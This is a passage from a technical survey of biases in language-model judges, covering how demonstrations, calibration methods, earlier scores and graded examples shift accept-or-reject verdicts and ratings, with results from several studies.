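These averages could hide a moderate shift. For each unequal split, Reif and Schwartz made one set of demonstrations with the first label in the majority and one with the second, then averaged the results. One of their measures is how far the average label probabilities are from an even split, regardless of which label is ahead. Suppose a model's probabilities already favour "yes" by 0.10, and unequal demonstrations shift them by 0.06 towards the more common label. The distance is then 0.16 with one set and 0.04 with the other, which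 still averages 0.10. The result therefore rules out a large general effect of a 6–2 split, but not a shift in a particular judge.

### Preferences that remain with balanced examples

Reif and Schwartz also measured how strongly ten models favor some labels over others across 279 tasks. Their second measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across the labels, divided by overall accuracy. If a judge is right on 90% of correct steps and 30% of wrong ones, with equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 60%, the standard deviation is 30 percentage points, and the measure is 0.5.

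With two demonstrations or none, the Llama-2 models scored 0.6 or more, and those without instruction tuning scored around 0.9. Eight demonstrations lowered the scores to around 0.4, and adding more lowered them little further. So even with eight or more demonstrations, the models often did much better on some labels than on others.

Bias depended heavily on the choice of demonstrations. Reif and Schwartz tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 with five sets of eight demonstrations on each task. The average bias across tasks was 0.35 with the least biased set for each task and 1.10 with the most biased.

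Neutral labels such as A and B reduced the bias in most cases but did not remove it. Instruction-tuned models given eight or more demonstrations were often more biased on tasks with these labels than on the full set of tasks.

### Contextual calibration: asking about nothing

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labeled data beyond the demonstrations. They ask the model about an input with no content and treat its answer as an estimate of the label prior. They call the method contextual calibration, in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale rather than matching scores to frequencies. For a judge, the procedure would be:

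1. Keep the instructions and demonstrations, but replace the step to be judged with "N/A".
2. Read the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" and rescale them to add up to 1. These are the estimated priors.
3. For a real step, divide the probability of each verdict by its prior.
4. Rescale the two results to add up to 1.

Suppose that most of a judge's demonstrations are rejections and that "N/A" gets 0.7 for "incorrect" and 0.3 for "correct". A correct step then gets 0.55 for "incorrect" and 0.45 for "correct", so the judge rejects it. Dividing by the priors gives 0.55 / 0.7 = 0.79 and 0.45 / 0.3 = 1.50. After rescaling, "correct" has 1.50 / 2.29 = 0.66, and the judge accepts the step. The table shows this step and two others, with invented probabilities:

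| Step | P(correct) before | P(correct) after | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 0.45 | 0.66 | reject | accept |
| Step with an obvious error | 0.15 | 0.29 | reject | reject |
| Step with a subtle error | 0.35 | 0.56 | reject | accept |

With two verdicts, the correction has the same effect as lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3. It recovers the correct step but also accepts the subtle error. The order of the three steps stays the same, so the correction matters mainly when a search uses a cutoff or combines scores. With three or more possible scores, the correction can also change the order, because dividing each score's probability by a different prior can raise one step's expected score more than another's.

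Zhao and colleagues averaged the estimates from "N/A", an empty input and a mask marker, and used the average to correct the model's answers. With four examples, the correction raised the small GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%, and the largest version's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. It added only 0.7 points to the largest version's accuracy on film reviews, which was already 93.6%.

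The gain from contextual calibration depended on the choice of empty input. In a test on film reviews with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man." Lu and colleagues also found that calibration raised accuracy considerably, but results still varied widely with the order of the examples, so correcting for a single estimate of the prior did not remove all the effects of order.

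### Random words from the same subject

An empty input can't reveal a bias that comes from the subject matter. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear example from a task in which GPT-J labeled tweets "hate" or "neutral". The model favored neither label when given random English words, but it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets.

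Their method, domain-context calibration, uses such words to estimate the prior. The program draws random words from the task's own unlabeled texts until it has an input of average length. It does this 20 times, averages the label probabilities and divides by them as before. On three tweet datasets with strong biases of this kind, the average scores with eight demonstrations were as follows. The measure is macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight:

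| Model | No correction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Fei and colleagues chose these datasets because the bias was strong, so the gains are larger than a developer should expect in general.

Both methods can fail when the input has two parts to compare. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QNLI, where the task is to determine whether a sentence answers a question. If both parts read "N/A", the model may treat them as a match because they are identical. The estimate then reflects this particular input rather than a general preference. Random words can also create accidental connections between the two parts.

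### Averaging over real inputs

Zhou and colleagues avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their method, batch calibration, averages the label probabilities over a batch of real, unlabeled inputs and uses the average as the prior. It needs no extra calls to the model, and about ten inputs were enough for good results. They compared the methods on Google's PaLM 2 models, with one demonstration per label:

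| Correction | PaLM 2-S, average of 13 tasks | PaLM 2-L, average of 13 tasks | PaLM 2-S on QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% | 81.2% |
| Contextual | 62.4% | 77.8% | 56.9% |
| Domain-context | 65.0% | 76.9% | 65.6% |
| Batch | 74.4% | 81.1% | 82.5% |

On the smaller model, both earlier methods did worse on average than no correction at all.

Batch calibration can misjudge reasoning steps because it treats any lean in the average toward one label as bias, even if most of the inputs really do have that label. Suppose a judge scores the probability that each of ten steps is correct. Eight steps are correct, and the judge gives six of them 0.95 and the other two 0.65. It gives the two wrong steps 0.10. With a cutoff of 0.5, all ten verdicts are right. But the average score is 0.72, so batch calibration raises the cutoff to 0.72 and rejects the two correct steps at 0.65.

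Batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on the paraphrase collection MRPC from 73.2% to 70.4%. This may be an example of the problem, since about two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that uses labeled data to set the strength of the correction. With PaLM 2-S, it reached 74.3% on MRPC, compared with 68.6% for the standard version.

### Leaving out one demonstration at a time

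Reif and Schwartz use the demonstrations to estimate the prior. Their leave-one-out calibration removes each demonstration from the prompt in turn and asks the model to label it using the others. If the demonstration stayed in the prompt, the model could copy its label.

The program then averages the results for each true label separately before combining them. This matters when one label is more common than the other. Suppose six of eight demonstrations are rejections. When the program leaves out each demonstration in turn, the judge gives "incorrect" an average probability of 0.9 on the six rejected steps and 0.5 on the two accepted ones. The plain average over all eight is 0.8, partly because most of these steps are wrong. The average of the two group averages is 0.7, the same prior as in the example above.

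With eight or 16 demonstrations, this method was clearly more accurate than contextual and domain-context calibration, and it reduced bias more. It was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning the model on 16 examples, with much less computation. But some bias remained, and the method needs several demonstrations to work well. If only one demonstration is an acceptance, leaving it out removes the only example of that verdict.

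### Little gain on instruction-tuned models

Most judges today are instruction-tuned models, and the earlier corrections often did not help them. Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration gave little or no improvement overall and could make instruction-tuned models less accurate and more biased. Domain-context calibration helped when there were few or no demonstrations, but with eight or more it mostly failed to improve instruction-tuned models. Fei's result for instruction-tuned GPT-3 was more favorable, but it came from only three datasets with strong subject-matter bias, so Reif and Schwartz's 279 tasks are a better general guide.

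They suspect that placeholders and strings of random words look too different from the inputs in instruction tuning. Leave-one-out calibration uses ordinary inputs and improved these models considerably, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

In 2025, Tan and colleagues retested two of the methods on the Qwen2.5 models, with three demonstrations chosen separately for each input. Batch calibration raised average accuracy over eight datasets by 2.4 points with the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.4 with the 7-billion-parameter one. Contextual calibration lowered it by 1.3 points with the smaller model and raised it by 0.8 with the larger. Results varied widely between tasks. With the larger model, contextual calibration raised accuracy by 12.8 points on one task and lowered it by 5.8 on QNLI. Tan and colleagues' own method, which trains a small network to predict the prior from the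 surprise of each demonstration, raised the average by 4.6 and 3.5 points respectively, but it needs labeled data.

### Applying the corrections to step judges

"N/A" is an awkward empty input for a step judge because a reasoning step that reads "N/A" is arguably a bad step, whereas a film review that reads "N/A" is neither positive nor negative. A judge with no general bias might give the "N/A" step 0.8 for "incorrect". Contextual calibration would then lower the cutoff for "correct" to 0.2, making the judge too lenient. Random words from other solutions have the same problem, since scrambled mathematics is usually wrong. Leave-one-out calibration avoids this problem because every demonstration contains a real step, although Reif and Schwartz did not test the method in a search.

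All these methods also need the probabilities of the verdict tokens. If a provider hides them, a program could estimate the prior by sampling verdicts repeatedly and reuse that estimate as long as the prompt stays the same, but it would still have to sample several verdicts for every step.

A judge that writes a long analysis before its verdict is harder to correct, because the analysis largely determines the verdict. Suppose the judge writes in its analysis that it found an error, then gives "correct" a probability of 0.02. Dividing by priors of 0.3 and 0.7 raises this only to about 0.05. If reject-heavy demonstrations have caused the judge to report faults that aren't there, the bias is already in the analysis, and correcting the last token's probability won't remove it.

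## Examples rated high or low, and earlier scores shown to the judge

Researchers have tested whether a judge's numerical scores shift when its prompt includes scored examples or a score from an earlier round. In all of these experiments, the judge rated finished texts or images, not reasoning steps or partial chains. The results show what can move a rating, but not how often a search would lose a correct path as a result.

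### One summary rated 1 or one rated 5

An early test, now mainly of historical interest, used two small open models, Orca-7B and Orca-13B. In *Which is better?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) had the models rate news summaries from 1 to 5 on relevance, consistency, coherence and fluency, then averaged the four ratings. The prompt had room for only one example, a summary that people had rated either 1 or 5 on the aspect in question.

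Kim and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of summaries. Tau is 1 if the judge and the human raters put every pair in the same order, and 0 if they disagree as often as they agree. If there were no ties, they would agree on the order of 72% of pairs at a tau of 0.447, and 59% at 0.176.

| Example in the prompt | Orca-7B | Orca-13B |
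|---|---|---|
| None | 0.347 | 0.447 |
| Rated 1 | 0.176 | 0.369 |
| Rated 5 | 0.285 | 0.409 |
| Rated 1, with reasons for the rating | 0.231 | 0.390 |
| Rated 5, with reasons for the rating | 0.273 | 0.413 |

Every example in the table lowered the correlation, and those rated 1 lowered it more. An example raised the correlation only when Orca-13B also had to explain its own ratings. In that case, tau rose from 0.422 without an example to 0.433 with one rated 5.

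Kim and colleagues also noticed that the judges tended to give higher scores after the example rated 5. The correlations can't confirm this, because Kendall's tau doesn't change when the scores of all summaries rise equally. The table does show that the judges became worse at telling better summaries from worse ones.

Most of the human ratings lay between 3 and 5, which complicates the comparison between the two examples. To rank such summaries, a judge mainly has to tell good ones from fairly good ones. An example rated 5 shows the top of that range, while one rated 1 shows a kind of summary the judge will rarely see. The low example may therefore have done more damage because it was unusual rather than because its score was low. On a set of mostly poor summaries, the result might have been the reverse. This matters for tree search, where most candidates can be poor, as in the Game of 24.

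Kim and colleagues suggest that the skew in the human ratings may also explain the judges' higher scores. But the judges saw only the rating in the example, so this explanation is less convincing.

### A newer judge and a weaker effect

With a much stronger judge, the order of the two examples reversed. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, gave GPT-5.4 about 1,750 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four responses per question. The judge scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10 and got credit only if the correct response had the single highest score.

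Without an example, the judge picked the right response for 71.7% of questions. Showing it a good response to another question, along with that response's score, raised this to 72.4%, and showing it a bad one raised it to 73.8%. An example from a different category of question also gave 72.4%. The margin of error on the baseline was about 2 points, so the gap between the good and bad examples could be chance.

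When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per response, accuracy rose to 81.5%, and adding the bad example raised it only to 81.7%. Their explanation is that the example had mainly reduced random variation in the scores, which averaging does better. Averaging cut the share of questions that ended in a tie for first place from a fifth, at one score per response, to 4.5%.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this about strictness. GPT-5.4 scored the examples itself, so a bad example response did not necessarily have a low score. And all four responses to a question were scored with the same example in the prompt, so anything that lowered all four scores equally would not have changed the accuracy.

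A balanced set of examples can also shift judges' average rating. In *Jury Duty* (2026), six judges rated images from 1 to 5, both with and without five example images in the prompt, one for each rating. The examples averaged 3, but they raised the judges' mean rating of Chinese images from 3.84 to between 3.90 and 3.98. The share of 5s grew by 4 to 7 percentage points, while the share of 1s and 2s stayed level or fell slightly. The shift is small, but it contradicts the idea that a judge's ratings move toward the average of the examples.

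None of these experiments varied the proportions of high and low examples in a larger set. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied them for accept-or-reject verdicts, and found that sets of mostly accepted examples raised acceptance, while sets of mostly rejected examples did not lower it.

### Changing the scale around the same answers

Li, Dou and colleagues were using a judge to rate a financial advice assistant when they noticed that adding a single example of a 4-point answer changed the scores of unrelated answers. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) begins with this observation but doesn't give the size or direction of the change, and its experiments test other parts of the prompt.

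They define scoring bias as a measurable change in a judge's scores when someone alters the scoring prompt but leaves the answer alone. This is broader than a score shift, since it includes cases where some scores rise and others fall by the same amount. Their standard prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5 and contained no reference answer. They then made one change at a time:

- listing the descriptions from 5 to 1, or in random order
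- replacing the numbers with letter grades (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v)
- adding a reference answer to the same question, marked with a score.

The table gives the share of scores that differed from those under the standard prompt, for 2,780 responses in a collection called BiGGen Bench:

| Judge | Listed 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
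| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

Most of the changes were small. When the descriptions were listed from 5 to 1, GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.29 points on average, or about 1.2 points if only the scores that changed are counted. Some changes may also be ordinary variation between runs. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make the judges repeatable, but Lail and Markham found that GPT-5.4 still varied at that setting.

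Reversing the list changed 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores but raised their rank correlation with human scores only slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.567 to 0.584.

The best score labels depended on the judge. Roman numerals improved GPT-4o's rank correlation with the reference scores on all four collections that Li and colleagues tested, but worsened Qwen3-8B's on all four. Letter grades improved DeepSeek-V3's on all four. A developer who copies a scale from someone else's prompt can't assume it will suit a different model.

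The score attached to a reference answer had a more regular effect. When that score was from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give similar scores to the answers they judged. A reference score of 5 did not shift scores toward 5, and it gave the best or nearly the best agreement with human ratings. Many of the changed scores in the last column of the table were therefore improvements.

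Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write a separate reference answer for each score from 1 to 4, so references with lower scores were also worse answers. A judge can see from a full-mark answer what a correct response contains, but it has little to check against when the reference is mediocre. To isolate the effect of the score, they would have had to attach different scores to the same text.

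*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports a similar result for complete solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Two alternative prompts changed how two open models from OpenAI used a 10-point scale, but the rankings under different prompts had correlations above 0.9. Each score was an average of 64 calls, which removes most of the random variation. In a search, such a change in score levels would matter mainly if the program used a fixed cutoff.

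### A low score from an earlier round

Systems that revise a text and judge it again can leave the earlier score in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether such a score acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates toward it. They took 20 texts of moderate to good quality, including summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers. Eight models rated each text from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the mark for acceptance, under three conditions:

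1. The plain prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring guide.
2. The revision prompt added a note that the text was a revision.
3. The anchored prompt added the same note, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number between 0 and 3.99. It was always below the acceptance threshold because, in the systems Kapetanovic and colleagues had in mind, an accepted text would not be judged again. Nothing shown to the judge indicated that the number was random.

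The three conditions let them split the total effect into two parts:

anchored − plain = (revision − plain) + (anchored − revision).

For one creative writing text, GPT-4.1's mean score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision prompt and 4.36 with the anchored prompt. The revision note accounts for 0.20 of the total 0.64-point fall. The remaining 0.44 cannot be attributed to the earlier score alone, because the anchored prompt also added the attempt number, and a judge might score a text more harshly if told it is a fourth attempt. Separating the two effects would require a prompt with the attempt number but no score.

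Over all 20 texts, the total effect varied widely between models:

| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

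The fall in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. The small rises in acceptance for the last two judges could be due to chance. Gemma's mean score fell much less than Llama-3.2-3B's, but Gemma lost more acceptances. The number of acceptances a judge loses depends on how many of its scores lie just above 4.0, where a small fall turns an acceptance into a rejection.

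Since the texts were fairly good, many scores started near the top of the scale, where they had more room to fall than to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this by looking only at cases where the plain score lay between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores there still fell by an average of 0.23 points, so the limited room to rise does not explain the result. The effect was weakest for code reviews, at 0.05 points, and between 0.28 and 0.34 points for the other kinds of text. Five texts of each kind are too few to conclude that technical material is unaffected.

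### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

For the creative writing text, GPT-4.1 gave a probability of 0.93 to a score beginning with 5 when it saw the plain prompt. With the anchored prompt, practically all the probability moved to scores beginning with 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. If the judge had averaged its own opinion with the earlier score, a 1.0 should have lowered the new score much more than a 3.9. The presence of a failing score or an attempt number seems to have mattered more than the size of the score.

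On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's new score rose by about 0.27 points for every point on the earlier score, a difference of almost 0.8 points between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. The size of the earlier score can therefore affect the same model's scoring of one text but not another.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the instructions, using the same summary. The total fall was 0.43 points with the ordinary instructions, 0.63 when the judge had to analyze each criterion in writing before scoring, and 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers. The warning made the judge's score almost independent of the size of the anchor, but the gap between the plain and anchored prompts remained. The warning also raised the mean score by about a quarter of a point under both prompts. The anchored mean was then 4.04, just above the mark for acceptance, so a developer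 who looked only at anchored scores could think the warning had solved the problem.

The warning worked better in a classification task with real data. GPT-4.1 sorted messages from a marketing compliance system into three classes, and its answers were compared with human labels. For 219 messages, the anchored prompt presented a wrong label as the earlier verdict. The wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% under the ordinary instructions. When the prompt included the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label.

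Another 222 messages tested whether GPT-4.1 would correct an older classifier's errors. It corrected 21.6% with the plain prompt, 23.0% with the revision prompt and 11.3% when it could see the old label. The revision note alone did not lower the correction rate on these messages.

Lowering a score after an earlier rejection can be reasonable, because a text that failed before is more likely to be weak. The earlier score carried no information in this experiment, but in a real system it usually would. However, the new score is then no longer independent of the earlier one. If a search program included a chain's earlier scores in the judge's prompt, one mistaken low score could make later low scores more likely, and the program would count them as independent evidence against the chain.

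### When the earlier score is correct

That study used only low earlier scores, so it cannot show whether a high score would raise ratings as much. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested both low and high suggested scores on 98 health research papers. Specialist reviewers had rated the papers from 1 to 4 for an internal assessment at a British university. Three language models reviewed the same papers, with or without a suggested score. The prompt attributed the suggestion to another model and instructed the reviewing model to depart from it only on substantial evidence.

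Suggesting the human score raised accuracy in all seven combinations of model and prompt that Preiss and Yang examined in detail. The gain ranged from 6 points, for one prompt with Llama-3.1-8B, to 20 points for Llama-3.1-405B, which went from 63.9% to 84.4%.

Their closer analysis used the Llama-3.1-8B prompt with the smallest gain. With the correct suggestion, the model fixed scores that had been too low and too high at the same rate, 46% (31 of 68 and 38 of 82). It also changed 51 of the 144 scores that had been right, even though the prompt now contained the right answer, so some of the apparent corrections were probably random changes too.

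Preiss and Yang also gave the model each of the four possible suggestions in turn. Its final score matched the suggestion 31.9% of the time, which they take as evidence that it did not simply copy. A model that gave each paper the same score regardless of the suggestion would have matched 25% of the time, so by that standard this small model made little use of the suggestions.

Preiss and Yang had another language model check how many of the human reviewers' points appeared in the generated reviews, with half credit for partial matches. For papers that the model had first scored too low, the reviews covered 76% to 79% of the strengths that the human reviewers had named. For papers first scored too high, they covered only 20% to 24% of the weaknesses. The suggested score could lower the model's score, but the review often still lacked the experts' reasons for a lower score. Preiss and Yang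 suggest that instruction-tuned models tend to write positively, which makes a favorable review easier to produce than a specific criticism.

A low score from a step judge is a weak basis for pruning if the judge doesn't give the right reason for it. The score may match an expert's on one item, but there is no reason to expect the judge to find the corresponding fault in the next.

Other people's opinions can change a judge's ratings even when they come without scores. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers from 1 to 5, with and without the views of six named people who had discussed the question. Seeing these views changed the ratings, making the discussion's influence on the answer look larger for some judges and smaller for others. Subtracting a fixed amount to correct for this would help some judges and make others worse.

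### Graded examples in two classrooms

Examples can make a judge more generous, and low scores in a prompt do not always make it harsher. In a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana, six language models graded short written answers alongside human teaching assistants. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts on 670 answers that the assistants had also graded. One prompt contained a rubric with the criteria for each point, another up to ten graded answers, and the third both.

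They counted how many criteria each model marked as met and compared this with the assistants' count:

| Prompt | Grading compared with the other prompts |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | Strictest |
| Graded answers only | Most lenient |
| Rubric and graded answers | In between |

The models were strictest with the rubric alone, more lenient with both the rubric and examples, and most lenient with examples alone. They judged about the same share of criteria correctly with all three prompts, so the more lenient prompts mostly replaced false rejections with false acceptances.

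The mix of grades does not easily explain the leniency. Most students' answers were good, but Poličar and colleagues chose examples to cover different combinations of met and unmet criteria, so the examples probably included more faulty answers than a random selection would have. If only the mix mattered, this should have made the models stricter. Perhaps the examples showed how loosely worded an answer the assistants would accept, while the rubric led the models to look for exact matches. The study did not test this.

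The order of the examples mattered in a study of Austrian school-leaving essays, *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026). Before Llama-3.3-70B graded a new essay, the researchers had it guess the grade of each example and then told it the correct one. Austrian grades run from 1, the best, to 5, a fail.

The model graded new essays too harshly when the examples ran from best to worst and too generously when they ran from worst to best. Its grades moved toward that of the last example, as in GPT-3's recency bias. With two mixed orders, both ending with a grade of 3, the model did worse on very good and very bad essays. The same problem appeared when the program selected examples for their similarity to the new essay, because one very good or very bad example could pull the grade toward its own.

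Kubesch and colleagues tested the order of examples during development and report the direction of the effect but not its size. The model also graded poorly overall. Without examples, it matched the human grade for 20.8% of exams, which is about what random guessing among five grades would give. With a best, an average and a failed essay as examples, it matched 25.7%. A single teacher had graded each exam, so some of the mismatches may reflect that teacher's taste. For the full test, Kubesch and colleagues kept the order from best to worst because it gave the most stable results, so the final grades may have been somewhat harsh.

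## Unequal numbers of accepted and rejected examples: a controlled test

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, by Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, tests unequal examples most directly, using accept-or-reject verdicts instead of ratings. The judge became far more lenient when three of its four examples were accepted answers, but it did not become stricter when three were rejected.

### The same answers with different examples

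The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, graded answers to questions about short videos. Another model wrote the answers from a few frames of each video. The judge received only the text of the question, the answer and a reference answer. It accepted direct and indirect matches and rejected everything else. The program took as the verdict whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability.

Each demonstration showed a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict. Ahmad and colleagues took them from the training questions of NExT-QA, where reference answers are often several words long. They used the same demonstrations on MSVD-QA, where most reference answers are single words.

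The judge saw the same 200 answers from each dataset, word for word, with each set of demonstrations, so only the demonstrations could have changed its verdicts. Two people marked the same answers without seeing those verdicts. They agreed on 85% of the NExT-QA answers and 86% of the MSVD-QA answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest. In the resulting consensus, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were accepted.

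| Accepted examples | NExT-QA: judge accepts | False acceptances | False rejections | MSVD-QA: judge accepts | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 |
| 2 of 4 (one set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 |
| 2 of 4 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 66.0% | 32 | 27 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 |

With three accepted examples, the judge accepted 66 (76%) of the 87 NExT-QA answers that the consensus had rejected. With the two balanced sets of examples, it accepted 38% and 46%. The three accepted examples also led to far fewer false rejections, which roughly offset the additional false acceptances. The judge made 73 errors in total with them, compared with 69 and 82 with the balanced sets.

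The jump also appeared on the full test sets. The judge accepted 82.2% of NExT-QA answers with the accept-heavy set and between 53.6% and 57.4% with the other three. On MSVD-QA, it accepted 82.7% with the accept-heavy set and between 66.4% and 67.6% with the others. These comparisons are less controlled, because the model that wrote the answers was also given the examples, which could have changed its answers.

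Prompts with more accepted than rejected examples are probably common, since developers tend to pick good answers as illustrations, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. In the self-evaluation search of Xie and colleagues, 82% of the verdicts in the printed program demonstrations were "correct", more than the three in four that shifted this judge.

### Why would only one direction work?

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already inclined to accept, so a set with more accepted examples strengthens that inclination, while a set with more rejected examples mostly only offsets it.

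An invented example shows what this explanation needs. Let the margin be the natural logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No", so the judge accepts an answer when the margin is above 0. Suppose that accept-heavy examples add 1 to every margin and reject-heavy examples subtract 1:

| Answers | Balanced examples | Accept-heavy | Reject-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 answers | 2.5 (accept) | 3.5 (accept) | 1.5 (accept) |
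| 3 answers | −0.5 (reject) | 0.5 (accept) | −1.5 (reject) |
| 1 answer | −3.0 (reject) | −2.0 (reject) | −4.0 (reject) |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 90% | 60% |

The accept-heavy and reject-heavy examples shift scores equally strongly, but only the accept-heavy ones change any verdicts, because the accepted answers are far above the cutoff and several rejected ones are just below it. A general lean toward acceptance isn't enough to produce this difference. If the six accepted answers had margins of 0.5, the reject-heavy examples would have flipped them all.

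The distinction matters for a search that uses the probability of "Yes" as its score. In the table, reject-heavy examples lower that probability from 0.92 to 0.82 for the six accepted answers and from 0.38 to 0.18 for the three near misses. Every score falls, although no verdict changes. In the real experiment, the reject-heavy examples may instead have left the margins unchanged. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the token probabilities that would show which happened, and they present their account as an interpretation.

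The evidence that this judge leaned toward acceptance is mixed. With balanced examples, it accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the consensus did, and one of its two MSVD-QA results was above the consensus and the other below. However, the consensus may have been lenient, because Claude sided with the more lenient person when the two people disagreed. If it always did so, the two people agreed on accepting only 41.5% of the NExT-QA answers, and the judge's 55% looks lenient by comparison.

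Without any examples, the judge accepted 55.1% of answers on the full NExT-QA test set and 77.7% on MSVD-QA. Only the MSVD-QA figure is well above the human rate from the 200-answer sample, yet the jump with accept-heavy examples was larger on NExT-QA. If the judge's lean toward accepting answers were the only cause, we would expect a larger jump on MSVD-QA.

Llama 3.1 8B does lean toward "yes" in at least one other task. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a phrase was a light verb construction, such as "take a walk". Given both positive and negative examples, Llama recognized most of the real cases but also accepted many false ones. Qwen 2.5 missed more real cases but wrongly accepted few.

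Models can also be biased toward answering "no". *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found this bias when models lacked the knowledge to answer yes-or-no questions. Letting them reason in writing tended to strengthen it, while offering an "I don't know" option generally reduced it. By Ahmad and colleagues' reasoning, a judge with this bias should respond strongly to reject-heavy examples and weakly to accept-heavy ones. A step judge might have this bias when it can't follow the mathematics.

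### Fourteen agreeable judges

Ahmad and colleagues see support for their account in an earlier study of lenient judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had marked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

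Most judges recognized more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also recognized the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so more judges of the same kind would not have caught them. A majority vote caught 19.2% of invalid comments, and a rule that let any four judges veto a comment caught 30.9%.

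A judge that accepts most bad items can still have high overall accuracy when most items are good. If 92.5% of comments are valid, a judge that accepts 96% of those and rejects 25% of the invalid ones is right about 91% of the time. In a search where only a quarter of the candidates are good, the same judge would be right only 43% of the time, and 70% of the candidates it accepted would be bad.

These results show that many judges are lenient, but they do not show that judges lean toward acceptance regardless of their examples. The judges' prompt included a worked example with the verdict "valid", so some of the leniency may have come from the prompt, in the way Ahmad and colleagues describe. Jain and colleagues did not compare this prompt with one whose example was judged invalid.

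### How far does the result go?

The rise in acceptance appears on both datasets and is too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that the number of accepted examples caused it, because the accept-heavy condition used only one set of four demonstrations. That set also had a different mix of question types. It had one question about causes, two about time and one asking for a description, while the other sets had two about causes and one of each other type.

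Ahmad and colleagues argue that the question types cannot matter much, because average acceptance with a single example ranged only from 56% to 66% across the three types. But those figures compare the types of question being judged, and the type of question used as an example might affect verdicts differently. The order of the examples was also fixed within each set, so the verdict on the last example may have contributed. Or the accepted examples may have happened to include loose matches that lowered the judge's standard. Comparing several accept-heavy sets would settle most of these doubts.

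The finding that reject-heavy examples had no effect also comes from only one set. For that set, it rules out a fall as large as the 20- to 30-point rise, but not a small one. The two balanced sets differed by 4.5 points on MSVD-QA, so variation between sets could easily hide a fall of two or three points. The study also did not include a set with four rejections. Ahmad and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 on NExT-QA between the share of accepted examples and the judge's acceptance rate. Without the accept-heavy set, the correlation becomes −0.99, based on only three data points. They therefore describe the result as a single jump rather than a steady trend.

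The judge was also a poor one. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

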